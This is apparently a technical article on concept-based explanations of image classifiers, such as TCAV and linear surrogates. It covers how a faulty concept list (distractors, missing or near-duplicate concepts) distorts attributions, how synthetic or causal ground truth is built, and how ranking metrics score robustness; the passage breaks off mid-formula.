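# Testing whether concept-based explanations survive a wrong list of concepts

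## What is a concept attribution, and in what ways can the list of concepts be wrong?

A concept-based explanation describes the output of a machine-learning model in terms that people already use, such as "wheels", "grass" or "stripes". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which turn the pixels of a photograph into long vectors of numbers, layer after layer, and end with one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. Neither the pixels nor the vectors in between mean much to a person. Older explanation methods highlight the regions of a photograph that most affect the output, which shows where the evidence is but not whether its colour, texture or shape mattered. A concept-based explanation instead starts from a list of named concepts, called the concept set. It gives each concept a number, called the concept attribution, for how much the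 model's output depends on that concept.

Whoever writes the list of concepts has to guess what the model might depend on. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a classifier on five kinds of animal and made sure that every training photograph of a dog contained snow. The trained model classified 76% of test photographs correctly when they showed snow and 12% when they did not. Snow is therefore a relevant concept, meaning one that the model uses for its prediction. An explanation can show this if "snow" is on the list. If the list contains only breeds and body parts, the explanation has to attribute snow's importance to other concepts or to none.

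### From photographs to concept activations

Post-hoc methods explain a trained model without retraining it. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, describe the two steps these methods usually follow. They first score every example for every concept (the concept activation), then turn those activations into one importance score per concept. The analyst supplies both the concept set and the examples, called the probe dataset, which is often not the data the model was trained on.

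The classic way to obtain activations comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To define "snow", the analyst gathers photographs with snow and a batch of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the vector $f_l(x)$ that each photograph $x$ produces at some layer $l$. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of vectors. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing to the snow side:

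$$v_c=\arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\big[\ell(v^{\top}f_l(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $D_c$ is the labelled collection for concept $c$, $y$ indicates whether the photograph shows the concept, and $\ell$ is the classifier's penalty for a wrong guess. The activation of a new photograph is the inner product $a_c(x)=v_c^{\top}f_l(x)$, which is large when the photograph's vector lies far in the snow direction.

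The procedure can require little data. For one class, dumbbells, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. However, the classifier always returns some direction, even when the "concept" is a random set of pictures. Abid and colleagues therefore tested each vector on held-out photographs and dropped every concept with an accuracy below 70%, which left 168 of their 170.

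Collecting photographs for thousands of concepts is laborious, but image-text models can make it unnecessary. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, represents images and phrases in the same space, so the similarity between a photograph and the word "snow" can serve as an activation without any labelling. Piratla and colleagues compare two ways of using CLIP. In O-CBM, the analyst looks for a direction in the explained model's own representation whose activations match CLIP's for the concept. In Y-CBM, the analyst uses CLIP's activations directly in the next step. The drawback of this shortcut is that CLIP can recognise snow in a photograph even if the explained model does not represent snow.

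### From activations to importance scores

One widely used scoring rule, Testing with CAVs or TCAV, also comes from Kim and colleagues. It measures what happens to the logit of a class when the representation of a photograph moves a tiny step along the CAV. Write $h_k$ for the part of the network that turns the layer's vector into the logit of class $k$. The sensitivity of that class to concept $c$ at photograph $x$ is

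$$S_{c,k}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_c)-h_k(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(f_l(x))\cdot v_c$$

and the TCAV score is the fraction of the class's examples $X_k$ for which it is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,k}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{c,k}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score of 0.9 for "snow" and the class "dog" means that a slight push towards snow raises the dog logit in nine out of ten dog photographs. The score doesn't measure how much the logit rises. A score of 0 means that the push never raises the logit, typically because it lowers it, so a concept with this score can still be important. A neutral score is near 0.5. To exclude meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues relearn each CAV, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5.

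The other common rule is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. With $z_k(x)$ for the explained model's logit and $C$ for the concept set, a linear surrogate is

$$z_k(x)\approx b+\sum_{c\in C} w_c\,a_c(x)$$

The analyst chooses the constant $b$ and the weights $w_c$ so that the right-hand side is as close as possible to the model's outputs (not the true labels) over the probe dataset, and treats each weight as the importance of its concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) apply this to a scene classifier. They used human annotations as activations and fitted a logistic regression to the classifier's predictions, with a penalty that favours short explanations. The explanation for "bedroom" still has 37 concepts. Bed comes first at +4.2, followed by coffee table at −1.5, sky at +1.3 and sofa at −1.3, down to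 flower at −0.1. A weight that large for sky in a bedroom is suspicious, especially since "windowpane" has its own entry.

The two rules respond differently to changes in the list. Basic TCAV scores each concept separately, so adding "keyboard" to the list doesn't change the score of "snow". Kim and colleagues also have a relative version that uses photographs of rival concepts as the negative examples, so a concept's score depends on which rivals it is compared with. A surrogate fits all its weights together, so adding or removing one concept can change the weights of all the others.

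In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), by contrast, the list of concepts is part of the model. In the design from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the network is trained to predict the listed concepts first and then compute the label from those predictions alone. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) name leakage as the first major problem of such models. Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information that isn't part of the concepts' meaning.

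### Predicting the label and being used by the model

If mountains and snow appear together in a collection of holiday photographs, and a dog classifier depends on snow, then "mountain" will predict the dog label quite well in that collection, even if the classifier doesn't use mountains. A model uses a concept if its output changes when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. *MCCE* (2024), a paper on explanations with unobserved concepts, therefore treats comparison with this causal effect as the gold standard for judging a concept-based explanation.

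Fitting a surrogate to the model's outputs instead of the true labels only partly solves this problem, because an accurate model's outputs correlate with nearly everything that the labels correlate with. Some researchers acknowledge this limit. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) match an image classifier's label and the outputs of separately trained concept detectors to rules written by experts, such as that a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and no fuzzy body. They say that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process. The rule explains why a specialist would agree with the label, which is useful, but it is not an attribution in the sense meant here.

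TCAV is also open to this confusion, even though it works on the inside of the model. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a network represents a concept from whether it uses that concept, and illustrates the difference with artificial images of coloured shapes. The class was "striped triangles", and in one version of the data only triangles could be red. TCAV then gave "red" a high score, along with "striped" and "triangle". Yet the model correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have used red. The CAV for "red" pointed partly in the direction of "triangle", so a step along it also added some "triangle".

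Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether models infer scenes from the concepts used to explain them. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the model detects the fixtures first and infers the room from them. They measured how well a simple classifier could learn each concept and compared this with how well the scene model had learned its classes, using a precision scale adjusted for how common each item is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" reached 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9% and "bathtub" 11.1%. If a concept is harder to learn than the scene it is meant to explain, the model may not be inferring the scene from that concept. The comparison does not prove this, because a concept that a network detects poorly can still contribute a little to its output, and the scores for "bathroom" and "toilet" are close.

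### How a list goes wrong, and what should happen to the scores

An attribution method is robust to misspecification if its scores still reflect what the model uses when the concept set is faulty. The requirements for robustness depend on the fault. For example, *Beyond Attribution* (2024) tests a method against two faults, missing concepts and correlated ones. The dog classifier illustrates these and a few more.

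**Distractors** are listed concepts that the model does not use, such as "keyboard", "bathtub" and "candlestick" in a list for a model that uses none of them. Adding them makes the set over-complete. A surrogate should give each distractor a score of about zero, and TCAV should score it no differently from a random direction. The concepts that do matter should also keep their order. If the model depends more on snow than on fur, snow should still rank above fur after someone adds fifty household objects. Over-complete sets are common because a generous list is less likely to leave out the concept that matters. In one experiment, Piratla and colleagues drew 2,020 words from annotators' notes and used them all. Long lists are also harder for people to check. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, and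 56.8% when they had 32.

**A missing relevant concept.** If "snow" is removed from the list, no set of scores for the remaining concepts can be right, because the most important concept is missing. A robust method should signal that the list is incomplete. For a surrogate, the natural signal is a poor fit, where the concept activations recover only a small share of the model's predictive performance and so have low completeness. The score for "fur" should stay roughly the same, without absorbing the score that belonged to "snow". According to *MCCE*, causal concept explanations usually assume that the data record every concept involved, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

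When a concept is missing from the list, a correlated concept can take over its weight. Suppose the list includes "mountain" but no longer includes "snow". A probe dataset has 100 photographs, 50 of them with snow, and mountains appear in 40 of the snowy photographs and 10 of the others. The model's dog score is 1 when there is snow and 0 when there is none. A least-squares surrogate that has both concepts correctly gives snow a weight of 1 and mountain a weight of 0. Without snow, the weight of mountain becomes the average score with mountains minus the average score without them, 40/50 − 10/50 = 0.6, even though the model has not changed. A robust method would keep the weight of mountain near zero and report the gap left by snow.

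Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. Abid and colleagues removed "snow" from their list and asked which concepts best explained the dog model's mistakes. Their scoring rule looks for a small mixture of concept vectors that would correct the prediction. The top five concepts were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. They regard such substitutes as hints at the missing concept, and hold that a user can still find it if the list is rich enough. That may work for a user who already suspects the background, but one who doesn't could as easily conclude from these five that the model responds to vehicles. A proxy's score is therefore safe to read as a hint only if it comes with a warning.

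**Near-duplicates.** If "snow" is put back on the list and "white ground" is added, with practically the same activations, the surrogate can determine only the sum of their two weights. The pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all fit equally well. A penalty on squared weights splits the sum equally, so if fur has a weight of 0.6, snow drops below it even though the model depends on snow as much as before. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for every split without negative values, so small accidents of the data determine the result. We can require that the pair's total stays stable and that the method marks the two concepts as interchangeable, but requiring one correct split would be too strict. TCAV scores each concept separately, so it doesn't divide the weight, but it gives both a high score, and a reader may count the same evidence twice. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts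 such as brown hair and black hair often have vectors far from perpendicular.

**Concepts that are too fine or too coarse.** The list could split "snow" into "fresh powder", "slush" and "packed ice". If these never overlap and together cover all snow, a surrogate with perfect activations gives each the full weight of 1. In practice each kind is rare, so each vector and weight is estimated from few photographs. The penalty that keeps explanations short also penalises using three weights where one would have been enough. A list that is too coarse might contain only "winter scene", which also covers frost, bare trees and scarves. Its weight then blends snow with things that the model ignores, and the analyst cannot tell from a high score which ingredient mattered. Under a sound method, the fine concepts should together explain as much as "snow" did alone. If the list has only the coarse concept,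 the method should show how much of the output remains unexplained. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice adjustable in a set of artificial robot pictures, where the shape of a foot can enter the list as one concept or as ten subtypes.

In ordinary image collections, several of these faults can occur together, and the analyst may not know which. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, CUB-200, which has 312 annotated concepts. They write that in CUB-200 and similar collections, it is unclear which concepts are relevant to the task and whether the list of concepts is complete, so they generate data from a rule they know.

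## How can a test be built in which the relevant concept is known?

To test an attribution method, researchers need a model for which they know the right scores. Nobody knows these scores for an ordinary image classifier, so researchers have to create a known answer. They can write a cue onto photographs, generate artificial images from a rule, program the model by hand, or change one concept at a time and measure how the output responds. The guarantee each method provides depends on whether the known answer is about the data or the trained model.

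### Planting a cue in photographs

The paper that introduced TCAV included such a test. Kim and colleagues took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote the name of the object at the bottom of each one, but replaced it with a random word with probability $p$, the noise level. At $p=0.3$, for example, a picture of a cab had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of "cab". They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could classify the pictures by the caption, by the object or by both.

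To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. Accuracy should stay high if a network recognises the object and fall if it depends on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class, the object and the caption. They derived the object's CAV from pictures of the class, and the caption's CAV from captioned pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

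For cabs, accuracy on caption-free pictures indicated that all four networks used the object more than the caption, and the TCAV score for the object was also high. For cucumbers, use of the object varied by network, with both caption-free accuracy and the object's TCAV score rising with the noise level. Kim and colleagues also used these networks to test saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. They showed the maps to 50 online workers and asked how important the object and the caption were to the model. The workers correctly judged which was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

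The cab result also shows why the caption-free check was necessary. At $p=0$ the caption was always correct, yet the network still relied mostly on the object. Anyone who assumed the caption was the relevant concept would have marked a correct explanation as wrong.

Kim and colleagues call their ground truth approximate, and there are two reasons to agree. A network's accuracy on pictures without captions doesn't show how much a caption affects its answer when there is one. A network might recognise cabs well without captions and still change its answer when a picture of a cab is captioned "cucumber". Swapping the captions would reveal this, but Kim and colleagues only removed them. Pictures without captions also differ from the captioned ones used in training, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from unfamiliarity. Later researchers added tags to photographs from the STL-10 collection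 in much the same way.

### Generating images from a rule

Researchers can also generate the images and the labels together. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, drew images with up to 15 different shapes. Each shape appears with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others, in a random place and in one of seven random colours. Every image has 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on the first five shapes. If $z_j$ is 1 when shape $j$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the labels are:

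$$\begin{aligned}
y_1&=\neg(z_1\land z_3)\lor z_4 & y_2&=z_2\lor z_3\lor z_4 & y_3&=(z_2\land z_3)\lor(z_4\land z_5)\\
y_4&=z_2\oplus z_3 & y_5&=z_2\lor z_5 & y_6&=\neg(z_1\lor z_4)\lor z_5\\
y_7&=(z_2\land z_3)\oplus z_5 & y_8&=(z_1\land z_5)\lor z_2 & y_9&=z_3\\
y_{10}&=(z_1\land z_2)\oplus z_4 & y_{11}&=\neg(z_3\lor z_5) & y_{12}&=z_1\lor z_4\lor z_5\\
y_{13}&=z_2\oplus z_3 & y_{14}&=\neg((z_1\land z_5)\lor z_4) & y_{15}&=z_4\oplus z_5
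\end{aligned}$$

The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\neg$ stand for "and", "or" and "not", and $\oplus$ (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Labels 4 and 13 are identical, so there are only 14 distinct rules.

Shapes 6 to 15 are distractors. They are independent of the first five shapes, so they carry no information about any label. Colour and position don't either. If a network gets all the labels right on new images, its accuracy can't come from a distractor. We couldn't be sure of this with the captions, because at low noise both the caption and the object predict the class.

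Knowing which shapes are relevant does not determine what their scores should be. The label $y_4$ is true when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present. Half of the images with shape 2 have this label, and so do half of the images without it. A linear surrogate therefore gives both shapes a weight of zero, even if its list is perfect and the network follows the rule exactly. Yeh and colleagues similarly note that TCAV assumes a first-order relationship between concepts and output. A test with such labels measures whether a method can handle both interactions and a faulty list, and the two failures look the same in the scores.

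Yeh and colleagues used the images to compare methods that find concepts without a supplied list. Each method returned five concept vectors, and 20 graduate students looked at the image patches closest to each vector and picked the shape those patches shared. Because the five relevant shapes were known, the researchers could count how many the students identified. The students identified all five with the paper's own method. They identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, and 3.0 with ACE, which clusters image regions and in this comparison chose among the clusters by TCAV score.

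The synthetic dataset that Mirhaji and colleagues built for FLUENT, their explanation framework, has more complicated rules. It has three classes and 16 concepts with invented names. Each concept is a distinct visual pattern, and an image shows several of them at random positions and sizes on a tiled background. Each class has two rules, and each rule names eight concepts. Here are the rules for two of the classes:

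| Class | At least one of each pair is present | All of these are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Kallow | Alorn or Vornex; Krad or Zandool | Guffit, Smeek, Hebda, Wexil |
| Kallow | Alorn or Vornex; Frib or Voop | Krad, Zandool, Heffix, Sorbax |
| Dadron | Hebda or Wexil; Heffix or Sorbax | Alorn, Vornex, Guffit, Smeek |
| Dadron | Hebda or Wexil; Krad or Zandool | Guffit, Smeek, Heffix, Sorbax |

Every image satisfies exactly one of the six rules, so the correct rule for each image is known. The eight concepts that the rule doesn't mention are distractors for that rule, but some of them are still relevant to the classifier as a whole. For example, the first Kallow rule doesn't mention Heffix, but Heffix can be evidence for Dadron, so it is useful for a classifier to check for Heffix in every image. Only four concepts (Floom, Opple, Yintar and Zorf) appear in no rule, so only these should get a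 score of zero for every class.

### Building the model by hand

An experimenter who sets a network's weights instead of training it knows what the network computes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide a collection of such networks, each paired with a matching synthetic dataset. They compare the pairs to unit tests in software engineering, which check one small function at a time. The methods they test score input features rather than concepts, but the same construction works if the inputs are concept values.

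The simplest network returns a weighted sum of its inputs. In another, a yes-or-no feature switches the weight of a numerical feature between two values. A third has features that cancel the effect of others. There is also one with built-in distractors, in which some inputs add the same amount $b$ to the logit $z_k$ of every class. The network then turns the logits into class probabilities with the softmax function, and $b$ drops out:

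$$\frac{e^{z_k+b}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+b}}=\frac{e^{b}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{b}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These inputs therefore never affect the prediction, and their correct score is zero. However, they do change each logit, so a method that measures the logit, as TCAV does, would give such an input an extreme score of 1 or 0, depending on the sign of its weight. Whether that is an error depends on whether the explanation is about the prediction or the logit, so a test has to specify this in advance.

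Lee and colleagues argue that ground truth derived from synthetic data is trustworthy only if the model is also hand-built. They cite the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. If a trained model produces a bad result, the explanation method may have failed, or the model may have learned something other than the intended rule. A hand-built model rules out the second possibility. Using this approach, they also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods.

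Hand-built networks, however, have little in common with the networks people want to explain. Lee and colleagues say they don't try to replicate real-world conditions. Hand-built networks also test concept attributions only in part. A network that receives "circle present" as an input doesn't need to recognise circles in pixels, so the test covers the step from concept activations to scores but not the step that produces the activations. For their image datasets, Lee and colleagues use trained networks instead and expect only that a well-trained model "might" get higher scores for the object than for the background.

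### Measuring the causal effect of a concept

The remaining option is to leave the trained network as it is and measure what it responds to. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal effect of a concept $C$ on the output $f(x)$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

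The notation $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to every image and leaving everything else unchanged, and $do(C=0)$ means removing it. The effect is the difference between the two average outputs. Comparing images that already contain the concept with those that don't would also include the effects of correlated concepts, as with mountains and snow.

An experimenter who controls the image generator can compute a concept's causal effect on a network's output exactly. Goyal and colleagues did this with images of a single bar, where the label was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept was its colour, red or green. For each test image, they generated a second one with the bar's colour switched but its position and width unchanged, then compared the network's outputs. In a first dataset, colour and orientation were unrelated. The causal effect of colour was zero, and the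 TCAV result also indicated that colour was unimportant. In a second dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network still gave the same prediction for both colours, so the causal effect remained zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused this error.

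The definition assumes that one concept can change while all others stay fixed, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. The result also depends on how the images are made, since pasting the same car into every street scene is a different intervention from filming streets with and without traffic. Because the causal effect is an average, opposite changes can cancel. If a network follows Yeh and colleagues' label $y_4$, adding shape 2 switches the output on when shape 3 is absent and off when shape 3 is present. Each case occurs half the time, so the causal effect is zero even though every output changes. Averaging the absolute changes gives 1.

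The same measurement works for a single image. In FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures, specific combinations of beak, wings, tail and other parts determine 50 classes. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend its design to silhouettes, time series and tables. The importance of part $S_j$ is the drop in output when the generator draws the same bird without it:

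$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

If a network has never seen a bird without a beak, its output could drop when the beak is removed because the image is unfamiliar, not because beaks are important to the network. FunnyBirds therefore includes birds with missing parts in its training data. Kim and colleagues' caption test lacked this precaution. The measurement uses the model's own outputs, so it remains valid for inaccurate models, such as a classifier used by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that has an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of only 0.63.

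Removing one part at a time can miss the importance of parts that can substitute for each other. Yeh and colleagues' label $y_5$ is true if shape 2 or shape 5 is present. In an image with both, removing either one changes nothing, so both would get a score of zero. An experimenter would also have to remove them together. Many explanation methods are also based on the formula for $g_j$ and estimate importance by masking parts of the input, so a benchmark that uses this formula to define the right answer may favour them.

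### When the model does not follow the rule

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. An attribution should describe the latter, including any spurious correlation that the model relies on. Generating images by a rule fixes only the features that determine the label. The classifier is trained on pixels and labels, not on the rule, so it may learn any computation that produces the right labels.

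Under the FLUENT rules, a network could separate Kallow from Dadron while ignoring Frib, Voop, Heffix and Sorbax. If an image contains Alorn or Vornex but neither Hebda nor Wexil, it must be Kallow. If it contains Hebda or Wexil but neither Alorn nor Vornex, it must be Dadron. If it contains something from both pairs, it is Dadron if Krad or Zandool is present, and Kallow otherwise. This shortcut is correct for every image of the two classes, but it skips half of the concepts that the second Kallow rule names. An explanation that gave Frib a score of zero would therefore describe such a network correctly but contradict the rule.

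Mirhaji and colleagues' own results also suggest that agreement with the rule is weak evidence about the classifier. One of their classifiers, based on ResNet-50, labelled only 39.0% of the synthetic test images correctly, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. FLUENT could still select the correct rule for 69.7% of the images because it gets most of its evidence from the separate concept detectors. The 69.7% therefore measures how well the system recovers the rule in the data.

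A small example shows what an intervention adds. Suppose the correct label is 1 if an image contains a circle and 0 otherwise. Of 1,000 images, 450 contain both a circle and a square, 50 contain only a circle, 50 contain only a square, and 450 contain neither. A square therefore appears in 90% of the images with a circle and 10% of those without one. Let $C$ and $S$ denote the presence of a circle and a square, and consider three networks that training might produce, each of which computes a score and predicts 1 if it is above 0.5.

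| Network's score | Correct labels | Average score with a square minus average score without | Causal effect of the circle | Causal effect of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 100% | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| $S$ | 90% | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.7C+0.3S$ | 100% | 0.86 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The third column compares existing images, and it makes the square look important for all three networks, including the one that doesn't use it. The last column distinguishes the networks. To get it, the experimenter draws every image with and without the square, leaves the circle unchanged, and averages the difference in the score.

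Measuring accuracy identifies only the second network, and only because the test includes the 100 images in which the shapes don't appear together. If the shapes always appeared together, all three networks would get every label right, and no analysis of the existing images could distinguish them. The third network is the hardest to detect because it labels every image correctly and removing the square never changes its predicted label, even though the square contributes 0.3 to the score. The experimenter has to record the score as well as the predicted label to detect this contribution.

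Retraining the same network from different random starting values (a different "seed") could produce another of the three. The experimenter should therefore train several networks and measure the causal effects in each one. Kim and colleagues relearn the CAV 500 times, but this is not a substitute because it repeats the explanation on the same network.

Few of these studies ran all the checks. Kim and colleagues removed the caption and measured accuracy, with one network per noise level. Goyal and colleagues ran the most direct check of the group by swapping the colour and measuring the change in output, but they describe only one network for each version of the bar data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues removed parts and recorded the change in output, also with one trained model per type of data. Yeh and colleagues removed no shapes in their toy experiment and relied on the shapes being independent.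 In a separate experiment on film reviews, they added short passages typical of each discovered concept to the end of every review. The model's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for the most negative concept and rose to 0.678 for the most positive one. Mirhaji and colleagues report a single seed and say that they did not rule out shortcuts through the background. Their dataset can show whether a system recovers a known rule, but it would need an intervention on the patterns before it could be used to grade attributions for the classifier.

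### Do results from toy images carry over to photographs?

Toy images are useful because they isolate one problem at a time. Lee and colleagues chose synthetic data for this reason, and argue that many of the behaviours they test, such as interactions between features, also occur in fields like healthcare and finance. If a method assigns importance to an unused colour when the image consists of one bar, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a street scene, where far more things are correlated. A toy test can also vary a single factor, such as the strength of a correlation, while everything else stays the same. The robot pictures of Skirzyński and colleagues also let the experimenter control the quality of the concept labels. LIBERTy, a benchmark for language models, applies the idea to text.

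Toy concepts, however, are unusually simple. A cross is either present or absent, looks almost the same every time, and in Yeh and colleagues' images is independent of everything else. Snow in photographs has no sharp boundary and tends to appear with mountains, bright light and thick coats. A network trained on a few simple patterns may also represent them much more cleanly than one trained on photographs, which would make a good CAV easier to find than in practice.

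The existing results suggest that a method's success on one test carries over to other tests less well than its failure does. TCAV passed the caption test, where the caption and the object occupy different parts of the picture, but failed the bar test, where colour and orientation belong to the same object and are correlated. Although both are controlled tests with simple cues, passing one did not predict the result of the other. Mirhaji and colleagues ran FLUENT on both synthetic images and field photographs of bees. On the synthetic images, the class implied by the selected rule was more accurate than the classifier's own label for all three ResNet classifiers, by 26.7 to 46.3 percentage points. On the bees, it was less accurate for all 12 classifiers, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. These results are not directly comparable, because all photographs of a bee group share the same concept labels,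 which were not checked against what is visible in each one, and because the ResNets performed much worse than the other classifiers on the synthetic images. Even so, the difference is a clear warning against assuming that a synthetic result holds for photographs.

A failure in a toy test is more informative, provided its cause also exists in photographs. Photographs certainly contain correlated concepts, but a failure caused by an exclusive-or label may matter little if image classifiers rarely combine concepts that way.

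Intervening on photographs directly would be better, and image-editing models now make this possible to some extent. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) instruct such a model to remove a concept from a photograph and change as little else as possible. For example, they remove the grass, the plastic or the roundness from pictures of golf balls. They then measure how much the classifier's probability for "golf ball" drops, and consider the removal successful if larger drops in this probability accompany larger drops in the concept's importance score.

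This gives up part of what made the toy tests reliable. If the probability falls, the cause could be the missing grass or some trace left by the editing. If it doesn't fall, the classifier may not use grass, or the editor may not have removed all of it. Removing the roundness of a golf ball changes the object itself, so other features may well change too. Using the explanation's scores to validate the edit is also a problem when the explanation itself is being tested, since a mismatch could come from either. A control edit would help separate the effect of the missing grass from that of editing traces. The experimenter could have the same model remove something of similar size that the classifier is unlikely to use, and subtract the resulting drop from the drop measured for grass.

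## How is robustness scored, and how is a real failure told from noise?

Once an experimenter knows which concepts a model uses, they can compare those concepts with the scores an explanation assigns. Suppose the model uses 12 concepts, and the analyst's list of 62 contains those 12 and 50 distractors. A perfect explanation ranks the 12 relevant concepts first. Most explanations fall short of this, and the same mistake can look very different in size depending on the measure used.

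### Scoring an explanation against the known answer

A simple measure is the average rank of the relevant concepts, where rank 1 goes to the highest score. In a perfect explanation, they occupy ranks 1 to 12, with an average of 6.5. In a random order, their average rank has an expected value of (1 + 62)/2 = 31.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.7, so an average of 25 could still be luck.

The average rank $\bar r$ also determines how many pairs are in the wrong order. Pairing each of the 12 relevant concepts with each of the 50 distractors gives 600 pairs, and the distractor ranks above the relevant concept in a fraction $(\bar r-6.5)/50$ of them. An average rank of 9 therefore means 5% of the pairs are in the wrong order.

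The average rank of the relevant concepts doesn't show where the mistakes are. One explanation might rank 11 relevant concepts first and the twelfth last, for an average of 10.7. Another might rank four distractors first, followed by all 12 relevant concepts, for an average of 10.5. A reader who checks only the top four concepts would find four relevant ones in the first explanation and none in the second.

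Top-k recall, the share of the relevant concepts that appear among the k highest-ranked ones, can separate these cases, as can the position of the highest distractor:

| Explanation | Average rank | Top-12 recall | Rank of the highest distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6.5 | 100% | 13 |
| One relevant concept last | 10.7 | 92% | 12 |
| Four distractors first | 10.5 | 67% | 1 |
| Random order (expected) | 31.5 | 19% | 1.2 |

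However, top-k recall depends on k. At k = 16, the explanation that starts with four distractors has a recall of 100% and the other still has 92%. The experimenter should fix k before seeing the results.

The score of the highest distractor is more informative than its rank, because it shows how much importance the method assigns to something the model ignores. It has to be compared with another score, such as that of the weakest relevant concept. It also rises as more distractors are added to the list. If distractor scores are independent, normally distributed noise around zero, the highest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above zero, the highest of 50 is 2.2 above, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above. This is a real problem for the reader of a long explanation. More data would reduce it, but would not reduce a bias towards particular distractors.

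A top-k score is also only as good as its criterion for a correct concept. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) measures the share of the top-ranked concepts that are present in the image. If an explanation names the horn as the main reason for the label "rhinoceros", for example, a horn should be visible. This catches some absurd explanations, but it doesn't test whether the model used the concept. A model can ignore a visible horn or use the absence of a concept as evidence.

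Negative scores complicate the ranking. In the bedroom explanation from Ramaswamy and colleagues, coffee table had a weight of −1.5, the second largest in size, because it counts against "bedroom". Sorting from the highest weight to the lowest puts it at the bottom, below any distractor with a weight of zero. Suppose every score is correct, with six of the 12 relevant concepts counting for a class, six counting against it, and all 50 distractors at zero. A signed ranking then puts the relevant concepts at ranks 1 to 6 and 57 to 62, so their average rank is 31.5, the same as expected from a random order.

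Ranking by absolute value, or by distance from 0.5 for TCAV, solves this problem. But a method that gives coffee table +1.5 would then score just as well, so the experimenter should separately count the relevant concepts whose scores have the wrong sign. Guessing would get half of the signs right. This count makes sense only for concepts with a consistent direction, which rules out the exclusive-or labels of Yeh and colleagues.

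To compare explanations from two different concept sets, we can count the pairs of concepts that the two explanations rank in opposite orders. Only concepts on both lists can enter the comparison. With $n$ shared concepts and $D$ such pairs, Kendall's tau is

$$\tau=1-\frac{4D}{n(n-1)}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The 12 relevant concepts form 66 pairs, so swapping two neighbours anywhere in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.97.

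Kendall's tau can be used on ordinary photographs because it doesn't require a known answer. For the same reason, a method that repeats the same mistake with every list gets a perfect score of 1. Distractors can also do damage that doesn't lower tau. If all 50 distractors rank above the 12 relevant concepts but leave the order of those 12 unchanged, tau is 1, while the average rank of the relevant concepts is 56.5, the worst possible value. A robustness test with a known answer should report both tau and the average rank.

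### What scores would an irrelevant concept get by chance?

An unused concept rarely gets a score of exactly zero. To judge whether a score is unusual, the experimenter needs a null distribution, the spread of scores that the method gives to concepts that cannot matter. One way to get it is to treat sets of random photographs as concepts, learn a CAV for each set and score them all. With $m$ random concepts, the p-value of a real concept is

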